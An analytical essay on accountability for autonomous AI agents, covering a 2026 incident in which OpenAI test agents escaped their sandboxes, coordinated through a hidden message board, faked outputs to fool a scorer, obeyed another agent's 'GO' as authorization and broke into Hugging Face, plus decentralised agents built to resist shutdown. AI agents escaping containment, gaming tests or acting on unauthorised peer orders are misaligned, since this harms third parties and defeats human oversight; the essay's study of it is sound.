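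## Autonomous agents under an identifiable operator

In the benefits case, everyone knows that the contractor operates the agent and can stop it within hours. Knowing who operates an agent makes it easier to stop it, get an explanation and find out who is at fault. These things get harder when agents are fast and numerous, pass work to one another, or reach their goals in ways nobody expected.

### A thousand copies of one mistake

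Suppose a national agency runs 1,000 copies of the benefits agent, all with the same faulty update. Each copy decides 200 claims an hour and gets 4% of them wrong. If people again take eight hours to notice the fault and halt the agents, the agents wrongly stop 64,000 payments (1,000 × 200 × 0.04 × 8). To limit the damage to 64 households, people would have to notice the fault and halt the agents within about 29 seconds.

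A single agent made 48 wrongful stops in the six hours before the office noticed. A thousand copies make that many in 22 seconds, but if they work in 1,000 local offices, each office still sees only eight wrongful stops an hour and may take the usual six hours to notice. To catch the errors sooner, somebody has to add up the reports from all the offices. Even if somebody noticed at once, another 16,000 households would lose their payments in the two hours it takes to halt the agents.

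Repair takes longer too. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to restore a payment, 100 caseworkers would need 20 working days to restore 64,000 payments. An appeals panel that hears 20 cases a day would need almost 13 years to hear that many appeals, unless it decided one test case and applied the result to the rest.

Blame may be no harder to assign than before. If a manager at the vendor knowingly released a bad update, he made one decision, whether it reached one agent or 1,000. But his duties before the release are greater if it will reach 1,000, because he is risking more people's income. He could first install the update on ten copies for an eight-hour day, which would limit the damage that day to 640 households.

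### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known security flaw. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. For this test, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

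Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the incident at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and shared ways to cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has since released.

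OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The date Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from METR.

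| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | They exchanged messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet. | A team at OpenAI saw an agent do this. |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the service. | An alert led responders to the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | They overloaded the service until it failed. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. |
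| 8–10 July | They set up a new message board and reached the internet again. | OpenAI did not know. |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | They had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | They gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in on 20 July. It began shutting the test down and went public the next day. |
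| 23–29 July | | OpenAI reported that it had shut down the model and its relatives, then found one more version still running. |

The victim cut the agents off a week before their operator knew about the attack. Luck may also have helped, since a large share of the agents stopped working at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

OpenAI's staff could have halted the test at any time, and on 27 June they also had an alert. Of Nancy Leveson's four conditions for control, they mainly lacked an accurate *model* of what was happening. They could see agents using an internal service as a message board but didn't treat this as a reason to stop the test.

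The responders' findings also failed to reach the people who needed them. A team had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had traced a board on 27 June. The service failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled this incident did not know about the message board. They approved repairs that happened to wipe it, without knowing that agents might build another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

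Shutting everything down also took several steps. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but the last related version of the model ran until 29 July. When agents can create accounts and leave tools for one another, the operator has to find all those accounts and tools before it can be sure the activity has ended.

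OpenAI's monitoring system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June somebody needed a reason to stop the test. Pausing by default is better when agents act faster than people can understand them.

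An hour is still a long time for some systems, such as the 1,000 benefits agents, which would wrongly stop 8,000 payments in that time. OpenAI says it is also working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, but if a benefits agency did this, a false alarm might halt thousands of correct payments. The two-day delay on stopped payments would serve the agency better, because people would no longer have to act faster than the agents.

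### Orders that no person gave

In an ordinary chain of delegation, we can trace an instruction back to someone with the authority to give it, but the chain in the Hugging Face attack had no such person at the top.

METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The recipients often passed on part of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator also assigned "recruiters", who persuaded agents with little computing budget left to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

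An exchange published by OpenAI shows how easily an agent can mistake a message for permission. One agent had paused after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test. Another agent, which had no right to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. This resistance is somewhat reassuring about the models, but an operator can't rely on it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

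Delegation can also cause harm without any agent intending it. Suppose one benefits agent asks a second to check whether a claimant's partner has moved in. The second asks a third to hold the payment until the check is finished, and the third stops it permanently. No person ordered the stop, and each agent can point to a request from another. A caseworker could reconstruct the mistake if every request recorded who made it, on whose authority and with what limits. The payment system could also reject any stop that doesn't trace back to a person's decision.

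Records help only if the agents can't alter them. METR found that agents had faked outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. They were meant to fool the test's automatic scorer and rarely seemed meant to deceive people, but an investigator who relied on the faked outputs would still have been misled.

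### Who gave an account

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, the day after it discovered the link. OpenAI presented more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own. A review of OpenAI's other training incidents uncovered the Medicare breach that the company later had to explain in Australia.

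This is a fuller account than most companies give after a failure, but OpenAI controlled much of the process. Three investigators worked at its offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and agreed with them on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's report therefore contains much more about the agents' conduct than about OpenAI's.

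METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows how hard it is to investigate a company that can decline to invite the investigator back.

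METR could ask questions and judge the answers, as a forum does under Bovens's definition of accountability, but it couldn't choose its subject freely or impose consequences. It worked more like an expert witness than a forum, which is still useful because a court or parliament can draw on an expert's findings.

Scale also made the investigation harder, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". People can check samples of this work, but someone then has to answer for mistakes in the analysis as well as in the original conduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how they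 affect the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

A second investigator can correct an operator's explanation. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they thought it would check whether they had found their answers honestly. OpenAI's summary also describes their interest in the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. This correction matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

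METR's work leaves some gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge from the report how far the instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying regardless of the consequences.

### How to divide the fault

Several organisations left openings that the agents used. The internal service ran on software from another company, JFrog, and that software had flaws nobody had reported. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left login details exposed on the public internet. A customer of the cloud company Modal ran an application that required no login. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included tasks that may be impossible.

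OpenAI bears more of the blame than Hugging Face or JFrog. Those two companies have duties to their own customers to fix their software, but any carelessness on their part doesn't excuse OpenAI. It had the main duty to contain the agents because it decided to run persistent agents with hacking skills and fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This may excuse the first escape in May, but it is a weaker excuse for July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take control of the internal service. They had good reason to expect that agents would get out again, though they couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

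OpenAI also did not monitor the models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, during this test, although it did so for most of its internal programming agents. Testing a model's full abilities may require removing the filters that block hacking, but testers can usually still monitor the model. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

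We can say with some confidence that OpenAI as a company was at fault, but it is harder to blame a particular employee. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have followed the rules they had, and the leaders who resumed testing on 7 July may not have heard what those staff knew. OpenAI is still reviewing this and has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can restart it. Until it publishes more, outsiders should be slow to blame the on-call staff, who are the most likely to end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

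Outside testers make responsibility harder to divide. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, mentions that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing contractor Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face one. When a contractor runs a test, it may control the network while the developer understands the model. A mistake in the network settings would be the contractor's fault, but the developer could share the blame if it knew the model tended to probe for weaknesses but did not tell the contractor. The two should agree before the test on who watches the agents, who can stop them, and who warns anyone they harm.

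### A theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga think that the difficulty goes deeper than unclear rules. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical proof that, once agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for some outcomes in an acceptable way. Their *Human-Agent Collective* is a group of people and AI agents that influence one another. They want any division of responsibility within it to satisfy four axioms:

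1. *Attributability*: only those who contributed causally to an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one member must bear more than a trivial share.
4. *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

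The proof concerns a *mixed feedback loop*, a circle of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the benefits office, such a loop might have four members. One agent proposes which payments to stop, and a second scores them for fraud. A caseworker confirms or rejects each stop, and a supervisor writes a summary of the rejections, which the first agent reads before its next round.

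Each agent also has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two quantities to get it: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Call the lowest score among the loop's agents *a*. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can bear responsibility for them.
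2. Because part of each agent's reasoning is hidden from the others, no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. No member's share can therefore exceed 1 − *a*, and *n* members can together bear at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. The shares have to add up to 1, so *n*(1 − *a*) must be at least 1.
5. This is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call the value 1 − 1/*n* the *Accountability Horizon*. In the benefits office, *n* is 4, so the horizon is 0.75. If both agents score 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2, so the four can together bear 0.8 and nobody can bear the remaining 0.2. If a collective has several loops, the smallest one sets the horizon. A collective without a mixed loop has no horizon, however autonomous its agents are.

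The arithmetic is correct, and the contradiction follows from the first, second and fourth axioms alone. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether we should accept those axioms and the limit on foresight in the second step.

### Testing the axioms

The Foreseeability Bound gives the wrong answer even in simple cases without AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, killing her. The foreseeable chance of her death was one in six, so the axiom limits his responsibility to about 17%. Nobody else was involved, so no one would be responsible for the other 83%. Most of us would hold him fully responsible, because he had no right to impose that risk. The chance of harm matters when we judge whether someone took an unreasonable risk, but it is a poor measure of how much blame they deserve.

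The revolver example is also a problem for the other half of the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that below the horizon an acceptable division of responsibility always exists. Their proof assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a legal test of causation rather than deriving it from the model, and it often fails when harm is rare. If four people at the benefits office each know that a given decision has a 4% chance of being wrong, the axiom lets them bear at most 16% of the responsibility between them.

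The limit on foresight in the second step has the opposite problem. People can foresee a common outcome without knowing what any particular agent is thinking. If at least one household wrongly loses its payment on 95 days out of 100, the caseworker can be 95% sure that it will happen tomorrow, even if the agents' reasoning is completely hidden from her. The proof concludes that members can assign the outcome only a low probability because they have little information about the loop, but this doesn't follow. One formula in the appendix includes the outcome's base rate, but the final limit leaves it out. Whether members can foresee the outcome may thus depend on whether we ask about a particular household or about any household.

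*Completeness* is also open to doubt. The benefits agent misread a rare combination of tax records despite careful testing, so it may be that nobody deserved blame. If so, leaving responsibility unassigned would accurately describe bad luck. Tibebu and Shemtaga call unassigned responsibility a failure of governance and cite Bovens, but none of his seven elements of accountability requires the shares to add up to 1.

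Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom, under which only a fraction *f* of the responsibility has to be assigned. This raises the horizon to 1 − *f*/*n*. If the benefits office has to assign only 0.8 of the responsibility, its horizon rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and the four members can just meet the requirement. They are right that an impossibility remains above the new horizon, but, as they acknowledge, the appropriate fraction is a moral choice.

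A deeper difficulty is that several people can each be fully to blame for the same outcome. If a manager at the vendor orders a colleague to release an update that both know has failed its tests, the colleague's guilt doesn't reduce the manager's, and a third participant's wouldn't reduce either of theirs. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two cars crash at a crossing and either could have prevented the crash by stopping.

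Tibebu and Shemtaga support full allocation by citing *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. The doctrine fits their axiom badly, because two defendants can each be liable for 100% of the loss. The victim is still paid only once, so total compensation is fixed even though total liability isn't. The theorem therefore suits dividing compensation better than dividing blame. But a legislature can decide who pays compensation, whether or not that party could foresee the harm.

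The theorem also lets software bear some of the responsibility. One of its worked examples is a hospital loop of one physician and two AI models, which falls well below the horizon because the lowest autonomy score is only 0.175. The physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility for an outcome of that loop, so the models must bear at least 0.175. Anyone who agrees with Dignum that only people and institutions can be responsible would find a responsibility gap even in this example.

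### Longer loops and invented collectives

According to the formula, longer loops make responsibility easier to assign. The horizon is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this and advise organisations to avoid small loops, although one sentence in their discussion mistakenly says that smaller loops leave fewer systems above the horizon.

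Suppose the benefits office adds a fifth member to the loop, a clerk who forwards the supervisor's summary to the first agent. Each member can still bear at most 0.2, but five shares can add up to 1, so the gap disappears. Nobody understands the agents any better, and claimants face one more person who can blame someone else. The problem of many hands would lead us to expect an extra person to widen the gap. An organisation could use the formula to justify adding clerks to close it.

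The third axiom offers some protection because it requires at least one member to bear a minimum share of the responsibility. If that minimum were 0.25, adding clerks who could each bear only 0.2 would never satisfy it. But Tibebu and Shemtaga don't specify the minimum, so the protection depends on the value chosen.

The model also measures autonomy in an unusual way, by how far an agent departs from its supervisor's judgement and knowledge. That departure matters for safety, but it is different from working without continuous direction. An agent that works alone for a month and does only what its supervisor would have approved scores 0, although nobody directed it.

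Other assumptions fit the Hugging Face incident poorly. The model keeps the pattern of influence fixed during the period under study, but the agents' message board grew from one agent to more than 50 within a few hours. The agents also communicated through a shared service, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say their model would need extra variables to represent one. The theorem doesn't apply to the loops in the board's discussions because they contained only agents. Including the staff who wiped the first board might create a mixed loop, but they didn't know they were influencing a conversation.

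Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated collectives and found no exceptions. This shows that their program follows their formulas. The unassigned share and the horizon come from the same equation, so a mismatch would have meant a programming error. They say the simulations check only the model's internal consistency. Their hospital, trading firm and government examples use invented numbers, so we don't know where any real institution would fall.

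The paper points out that a perfect audit record of a failure can show what happened, but it can't give people foresight they lacked at the time. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, an audit may not make it possible to blame anyone, though it may still show who should act differently next time.

Its advice to avoid feedback loops is harder to accept. If the first benefits agent never learned which stops the caseworker had rejected, the loop would disappear and the theorem would no longer apply, but the agent might repeat the same mistakes for months. This is why Dobbe wants more feedback between people and systems.

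Most of the impossibility disappears if responsibility doesn't have to be divided into individual shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning it to coalitions, and concede that their result "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Forums already treat companies this way. *The Accountability Horizon* is mainly about shares of blame, despite its title, and a company can be accountable before anyone has worked those out. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to stop the agents, explain what they had done and help repair the damage, whatever share of the blame belonged to each of 700 agents or to the on-call staff. The law can give operators these duties in advance.

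## Decentralised agents that no single party can stop

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because, as an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional explains, their model files never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged those computers. If an agent runs on infrastructure that no single party controls, nobody can shut it down this way.

### Autonomy and sovereignty

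In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask who has *override power*, the ability to intervene decisively when a system has to stop or change. An agent is sovereign to the extent that no single outside party can end its operation.

The benefits agent is autonomous but not sovereign. An agent can also be sovereign with hardly any autonomy. For example, a blockchain program that sends €10 to the same charity every Monday has almost no autonomy, since it follows one rigid rule, but it may keep paying after the charity turns out to be a fraud and everyone involved wants it to stop.

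Hu and Rong use "sovereignty" to mean only that an agent is hard to terminate, not that it has a right to rule or to keep running. Sovereignty in this sense doesn't come from intelligence. If the office ran one copy of the benefits agent on a rented cloud server and another on decentralised infrastructure, the two copies would make the same decisions, but only the first would depend on a company that could shut it down.

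Sovereignty is also a matter of degree. Hu and Rong use the term *infrastructural hardness* for how strongly an agent's underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. At the soft end, one company runs everything and can obey a court order. At the hard end, not even the original developers can intervene. A system is harder if many independent computers run it, if only the agent controls its money, if changes need wide agreement, or if nobody can alter the code after release. An agent can be hard in one respect and soft in another. For example, a social media company may be able to delete an agent's account even if nobody can seize its money.

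If enough people act together, they may be able to stop even a program that no single party can stop. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) mentions The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum. In 2016 the community halted it by changing the rules of the whole network, over the objections of some members. That was possible because a great deal of money was at stake. Sixty-four households whose payments had stopped would find it much harder to persuade thousands of strangers to change a global network.

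### Who answers for what runs on top

A decentralised agent depends on several layers of infrastructure, each with its own providers. Hu and Rong examine each layer and find that every provider has a reason not to take responsibility for what runs on the layers above.

Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" across the layers that support a decentralised agent. Cable companies carry encrypted traffic that they can't read, and we don't hold a highway authority accountable for where drivers go. Blockchain operators process any valid transaction, whatever its purpose. Someone who rents out a computer can't see inside the sealed part of its processor, which the manufacturer designed so that even the manufacturer can't look inside. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue it or send it to prison.

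A cable company has a better excuse than someone who rents his computer to strangers on the understanding that he will never learn what they do with it. The company serves everybody and couldn't operate if it had to judge every message, while the computer's owner has chosen not to know. He is like a landlord who rents a locked room to an anonymous tenant. The landlord may have done nothing wrong at first, but he can't plead ignorance once the police tell him that stolen goods are passing through the room.

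Some of Ethereum's block builders refused Tornado Cash transactions without breaking the blockchain's rules, although Hu and Rong also write that those who process a blockchain's transactions can't refuse particular programs without breaking its rules.

In Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, an actor explains its own conduct. The owner of the computer can explain why he accepts work from unknown customers and what he did when he heard about the harm, but not why the agent stopped a payment. A forum that questioned every provider in this way might learn a lot, but it still wouldn't find anyone who could answer for the agent's decision.

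### Nobody to address, or nobody who can act

Most rules work by telling somebody what to do, whether they require a licence or safety assessment before any harm occurs or impose a fine afterwards. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong call this method *normative address* and argue that decentralised AI can defeat it in two ways.

A *missing addressee* means that no one can identify a party to whom a rule or sanction could be directed. Hu and Rong call this the accountability gap. An *incapacitation gap* means that the authorities can find and compel somebody, but doing so doesn't change the running system, as with Tornado Cash.

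Identifying who is responsible for an agent and stopping it are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. If someone runs a fraudulent agent under a false name on an ordinary cloud server, investigators may not know whom to summon, but the cloud company can switch the agent off. If a well-known professor publicly releases an agent that no one can stop, everyone knows whom to summon, but the professor can't switch it off either.

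Hu and Rong identify four things that rule-givers take for granted. The table adds what each failure does to governability, accountability and responsibility.

| What rule-givers presuppose | How it can fail | What is lost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identifiability*: they know whom to address. | Someone launches an agent under a false name. | Accountability, because no forum has anyone to question | A host may be able to stop the agent, and the unknown launcher may deserve blame. |
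| *Detectability*: they can see whether people comply. | The agent runs in a sealed part of a processor. | Some governability, because nobody can observe the agent's workings, and some accountability, because a forum can't check what it hears | People can still observe the agent's effects and any payments on a public ledger. |
| *Jurisdiction*: they have authority over the person. | The operator lives in a country that won't cooperate. | Accountability to that particular forum | The operator can stop the agent, and a forum in her own country can question her. |
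| *Responsiveness*: the person can understand the rule and make the system follow it. | The launcher is willing to help but has no control over the agent. | Governability, at least by her | She can explain what she did, pay compensation and deserve blame. |

The failures can also combine. If someone launches an agent anonymously and gives up control of it, the authorities have no one to question, and even if they found her, she could not help them.

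The four failures make a rule harder to enforce, but they don't remove blame. Whether someone did wrong depends on what they knew and could control at the time.

Decentralised AI can defeat one classical aim of criminal justice, incapacitation, without defeating the other three: retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation. Hu and Rong go too far when they write that it defeats all four at once. Imprisoning Tornado Cash's co-founder did not stop the program, so incapacitation failed. But a court can still give a convicted developer the punishment he deserves, he can still reform, and his punishment may deter other developers. Retribution and rehabilitation fail only if nobody can find the developer. Deterrence may work even then, if people considering launching an agent can't be sure of staying hidden.

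### What the builders told researchers

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues held 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people who had experience deploying decentralised agents. They found participants by writing to known developers and asking the first interviewees to suggest others. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from an Ethereum summit in 2025. One researcher coded the material while the others reviewed it, and together they grouped the codes into themes.

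The interviewees' main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another explained that if an agent alone holds the keys to a stock of cryptocurrency, no founder can suddenly sell it all and leave other investors with the loss. Interviewees also disliked the power of large companies over centralised AI. They saw an agent without an off switch as safer, because whoever holds the switch might abuse it.

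Infrastructure can prevent people from tampering with an agent, but it does not make the agent reliable. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them without touching the code. In the Spore.fun experiment, hostile users filled an agent's social media feed with posts about a certain token until the agent treated the token as its own. An operator could normally pause such an agent and correct its records. A decentralised agent has no operator unless its designers provide one, which brings back the human control they wanted to remove.

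The interviewees disagreed about how hard it is to stop today's agents. A developer at a games studio said that an agent with all its logic on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or the outside services they use. A developer at a cloud provider worried that it is very hard to prove an agent has shut down for good, and suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions.

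One developer's remark suggests that builders may feel more responsible than the theory implies. Other people had launched a cryptocurrency around the agent, but the developer said their own team kept it running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This is a participant's opinion, not a court's ruling, but the developer ties responsibility to control much as the law often does.

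Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that people who recommend one another tend to have similar backgrounds. Most interviewees were developers, founders or researchers. The study therefore explains well why people build these agents, but we learn much less from it about the people they affect, who might view off switches differently if, for example, they had lost their rent money to an agent.

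### Three agents and the people they depended on

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt at a sovereign agent. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its core developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala, a company that provides decentralised computing, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the currency's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can produce offspring with randomly altered settings. If the currency doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts down automatically.

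The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations (two, six, four and one). By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. In May 2026, Hu and Rong still described Spore.fun as operational and credited it with five generations, so it may not have produced a sixth.

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong call Spore.fun "near-maximally sovereign", because even its developers can't terminate an agent or get at its money. That may be true of a single agent once it is running, but people influenced the experiment at almost every other point:

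- The developers wrote the rules of survival. One told Hu and colleagues that they had added a "kill-switch", which makes the server stop running an agent whose market value falls for two weeks.
- They also changed the software between generations, after automated traders had bought up new currencies at the moment of launch and left little for anyone else.
- Phala describes its own servers as the agents' host.
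- According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's currency voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring.
- The agents needed a social media platform, X, to attract buyers, and the buyers' money to pay for their computing.

The kill switch is an automatic rule, so it is compatible with the claim that nobody can end an agent at will. But the developers chose that rule and could have chosen another, such as one that shut down an agent after a set number of verified complaints. Their design protected the agents from interference by the developers, but not from the effects of losing popularity.

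Truth Terminal was a milder case, because X could have suspended its account and its creator, Andy Ayrey, was publicly known. Ayrey created it as performance art, and it debuted in June 2024 as a chatbot that ran its own account on X. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans then launched a cryptocurrency whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. According to Hu and colleagues, Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with trustees to guide its development. Such a trust could have answered for the agent. But Hu and colleagues warn that this depends on a cooperative creator, and a less scrupulous one might not set up a trust.

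Freysa was an agent that controlled a prize fund. Members of the public tried to persuade it to pay out, and nobody could overrule its decision. Its designers gave it control of nothing else, so the worst direct result of a bad decision was that the wrong person won. This is a sensible limit for anyone who insists on an agent without an override, but unfortunately it appears more often in games than in serious proposals.

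Hu and Rong present these cases as points on a spectrum, and they don't report what became of Truth Terminal or Freysa. The three cases provide little evidence that anyone has yet built an agent that doesn't depend on people. One basic reason, according to *Hyperdimensional*, is that advanced language models are expensive to run, so an agent has to keep finding money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also finds that technical barriers remain.

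Those barriers may not last. The *Hyperdimensional* essay calls such agents inevitable and describes people its author has met, some of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of these agents on purpose. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can't be unsafe. Anyone who deliberately released such agents would be responsible for that choice, even if their arrival was inevitable.

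### Whether responsibility disappears

Hu and Rong think that decentralised AI creates a more radical responsibility gap than the one Andreas Matthias described. In his cases, people are involved but none of them had enough knowledge or control to be held responsible. In Hu and Rong's extreme case, an unknown person launches an agent based on a model that unknown others have altered, and the agent runs on strangers' machines and pays its own expenses. That leaves no developer to punish or operator to compel, and they conclude that "the category of responsible agent is absent".

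This is a mistake, because there can be a culprit even when no one can find them. Someone who sets fire to a warehouse and escapes unseen is to blame from the day of the fire, even if the police have no suspect and take ten years to catch her.

Like Hart's drunken captain, someone who launches a harmful agent has chosen to give up control, knowing that nobody will be able to correct the agent afterwards. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals, which have no owner to answer for the damage they cause, and note that abandoning an animal is often a crime, whatever the animal does afterwards.

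She might still have a defence if she had a good reason for leaving out an off switch, as the charity with the relief fund did. It also matters how much testing she did and whether she limited the money the agent could control.

Other people can share the blame. Suppose an agent starts sending fake rent demands to people on benefits. A trader who bought $20 of its currency for fun last month did not know this would happen. But if another trader spends $20,000 on the currency to keep the agent going after newspapers report the fraud, she is knowingly funding it. The same reasoning applies to a host who learns that the agent is running on his computer and can disconnect it, though the sealed processor may prevent him from ever finding out.

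Blame is harder to assign when agents reproduce. Suppose an agent copies itself with random changes, and a copy in the fifth generation invents a fraud that the launcher couldn't have foreseen. She did foresee that there would be copies nobody had tested or could recall, and she released the first one anyway. If investors voted for the purpose that led to the fraud, they may share the blame.

Forward-looking responsibility can disappear. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent whose owner dies, loses the keys to it, or belongs to an online group whose members drift away. The agent keeps trading, and nothing on the blockchain marks the change. Because nobody is watching it any more, a shift in its behaviour goes unnoticed. A dead owner can't have a duty to warn anyone, though we can still blame him for carelessness.

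A living launcher can, and she may also owe investigators an explanation of how the agent works. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong suggest that Goetze's idea of moral entanglement may apply here, which would give her these duties whether or not she was to blame.

Even when an agent is decentralised, someone is often to blame for the harm it causes, but this doesn't help the victims much if they can't find that person. They still need somebody to limit the damage.

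### Rules built into the infrastructure

One way to limit the damage is to stop cooperating with the agent. If the benefits agent were beyond everyone's control, the office could tell its payment system to ignore the agent's decisions. The agent would still decide 200 claims an hour, but its decisions would have no effect. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the points where agents interact with other systems. For example, websites could remove an agent from their listings, and the issuers of some digital currencies could freeze its funds. They compare this to quarantine. It works if an agent needs other people's cooperation to do harm, but less well if the agent only has to send convincing letters.

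Hu and Rong want to build such limits into the infrastructure from the start. They rely on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rule. A *regulative rule* tells people how to do something they could do without the rule. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. A *constitutive rule* defines what counts as doing the activity at all, as in chess, where moving a rook diagonally doesn't count as a move.

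In the benefits office, a law that requires caseworkers to give two days' notice before stopping a payment is regulative. The rule is constitutive if a stop without that notice doesn't count as a valid instruction in the payment system. Hu and Rong compare constitutive rules to a barrier in the middle of a road, which works whether or not the driver has read the traffic laws. Such a rule therefore works even if the agent doesn't understand it and nobody can find the agent's owner.

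These rules have to be in place before the agent acts, so their authors need to foresee the harm.

Hu and Rong discuss two proposed standards for Ethereum as early examples. In May 2026 both were still drafts, and neither was in wide use.

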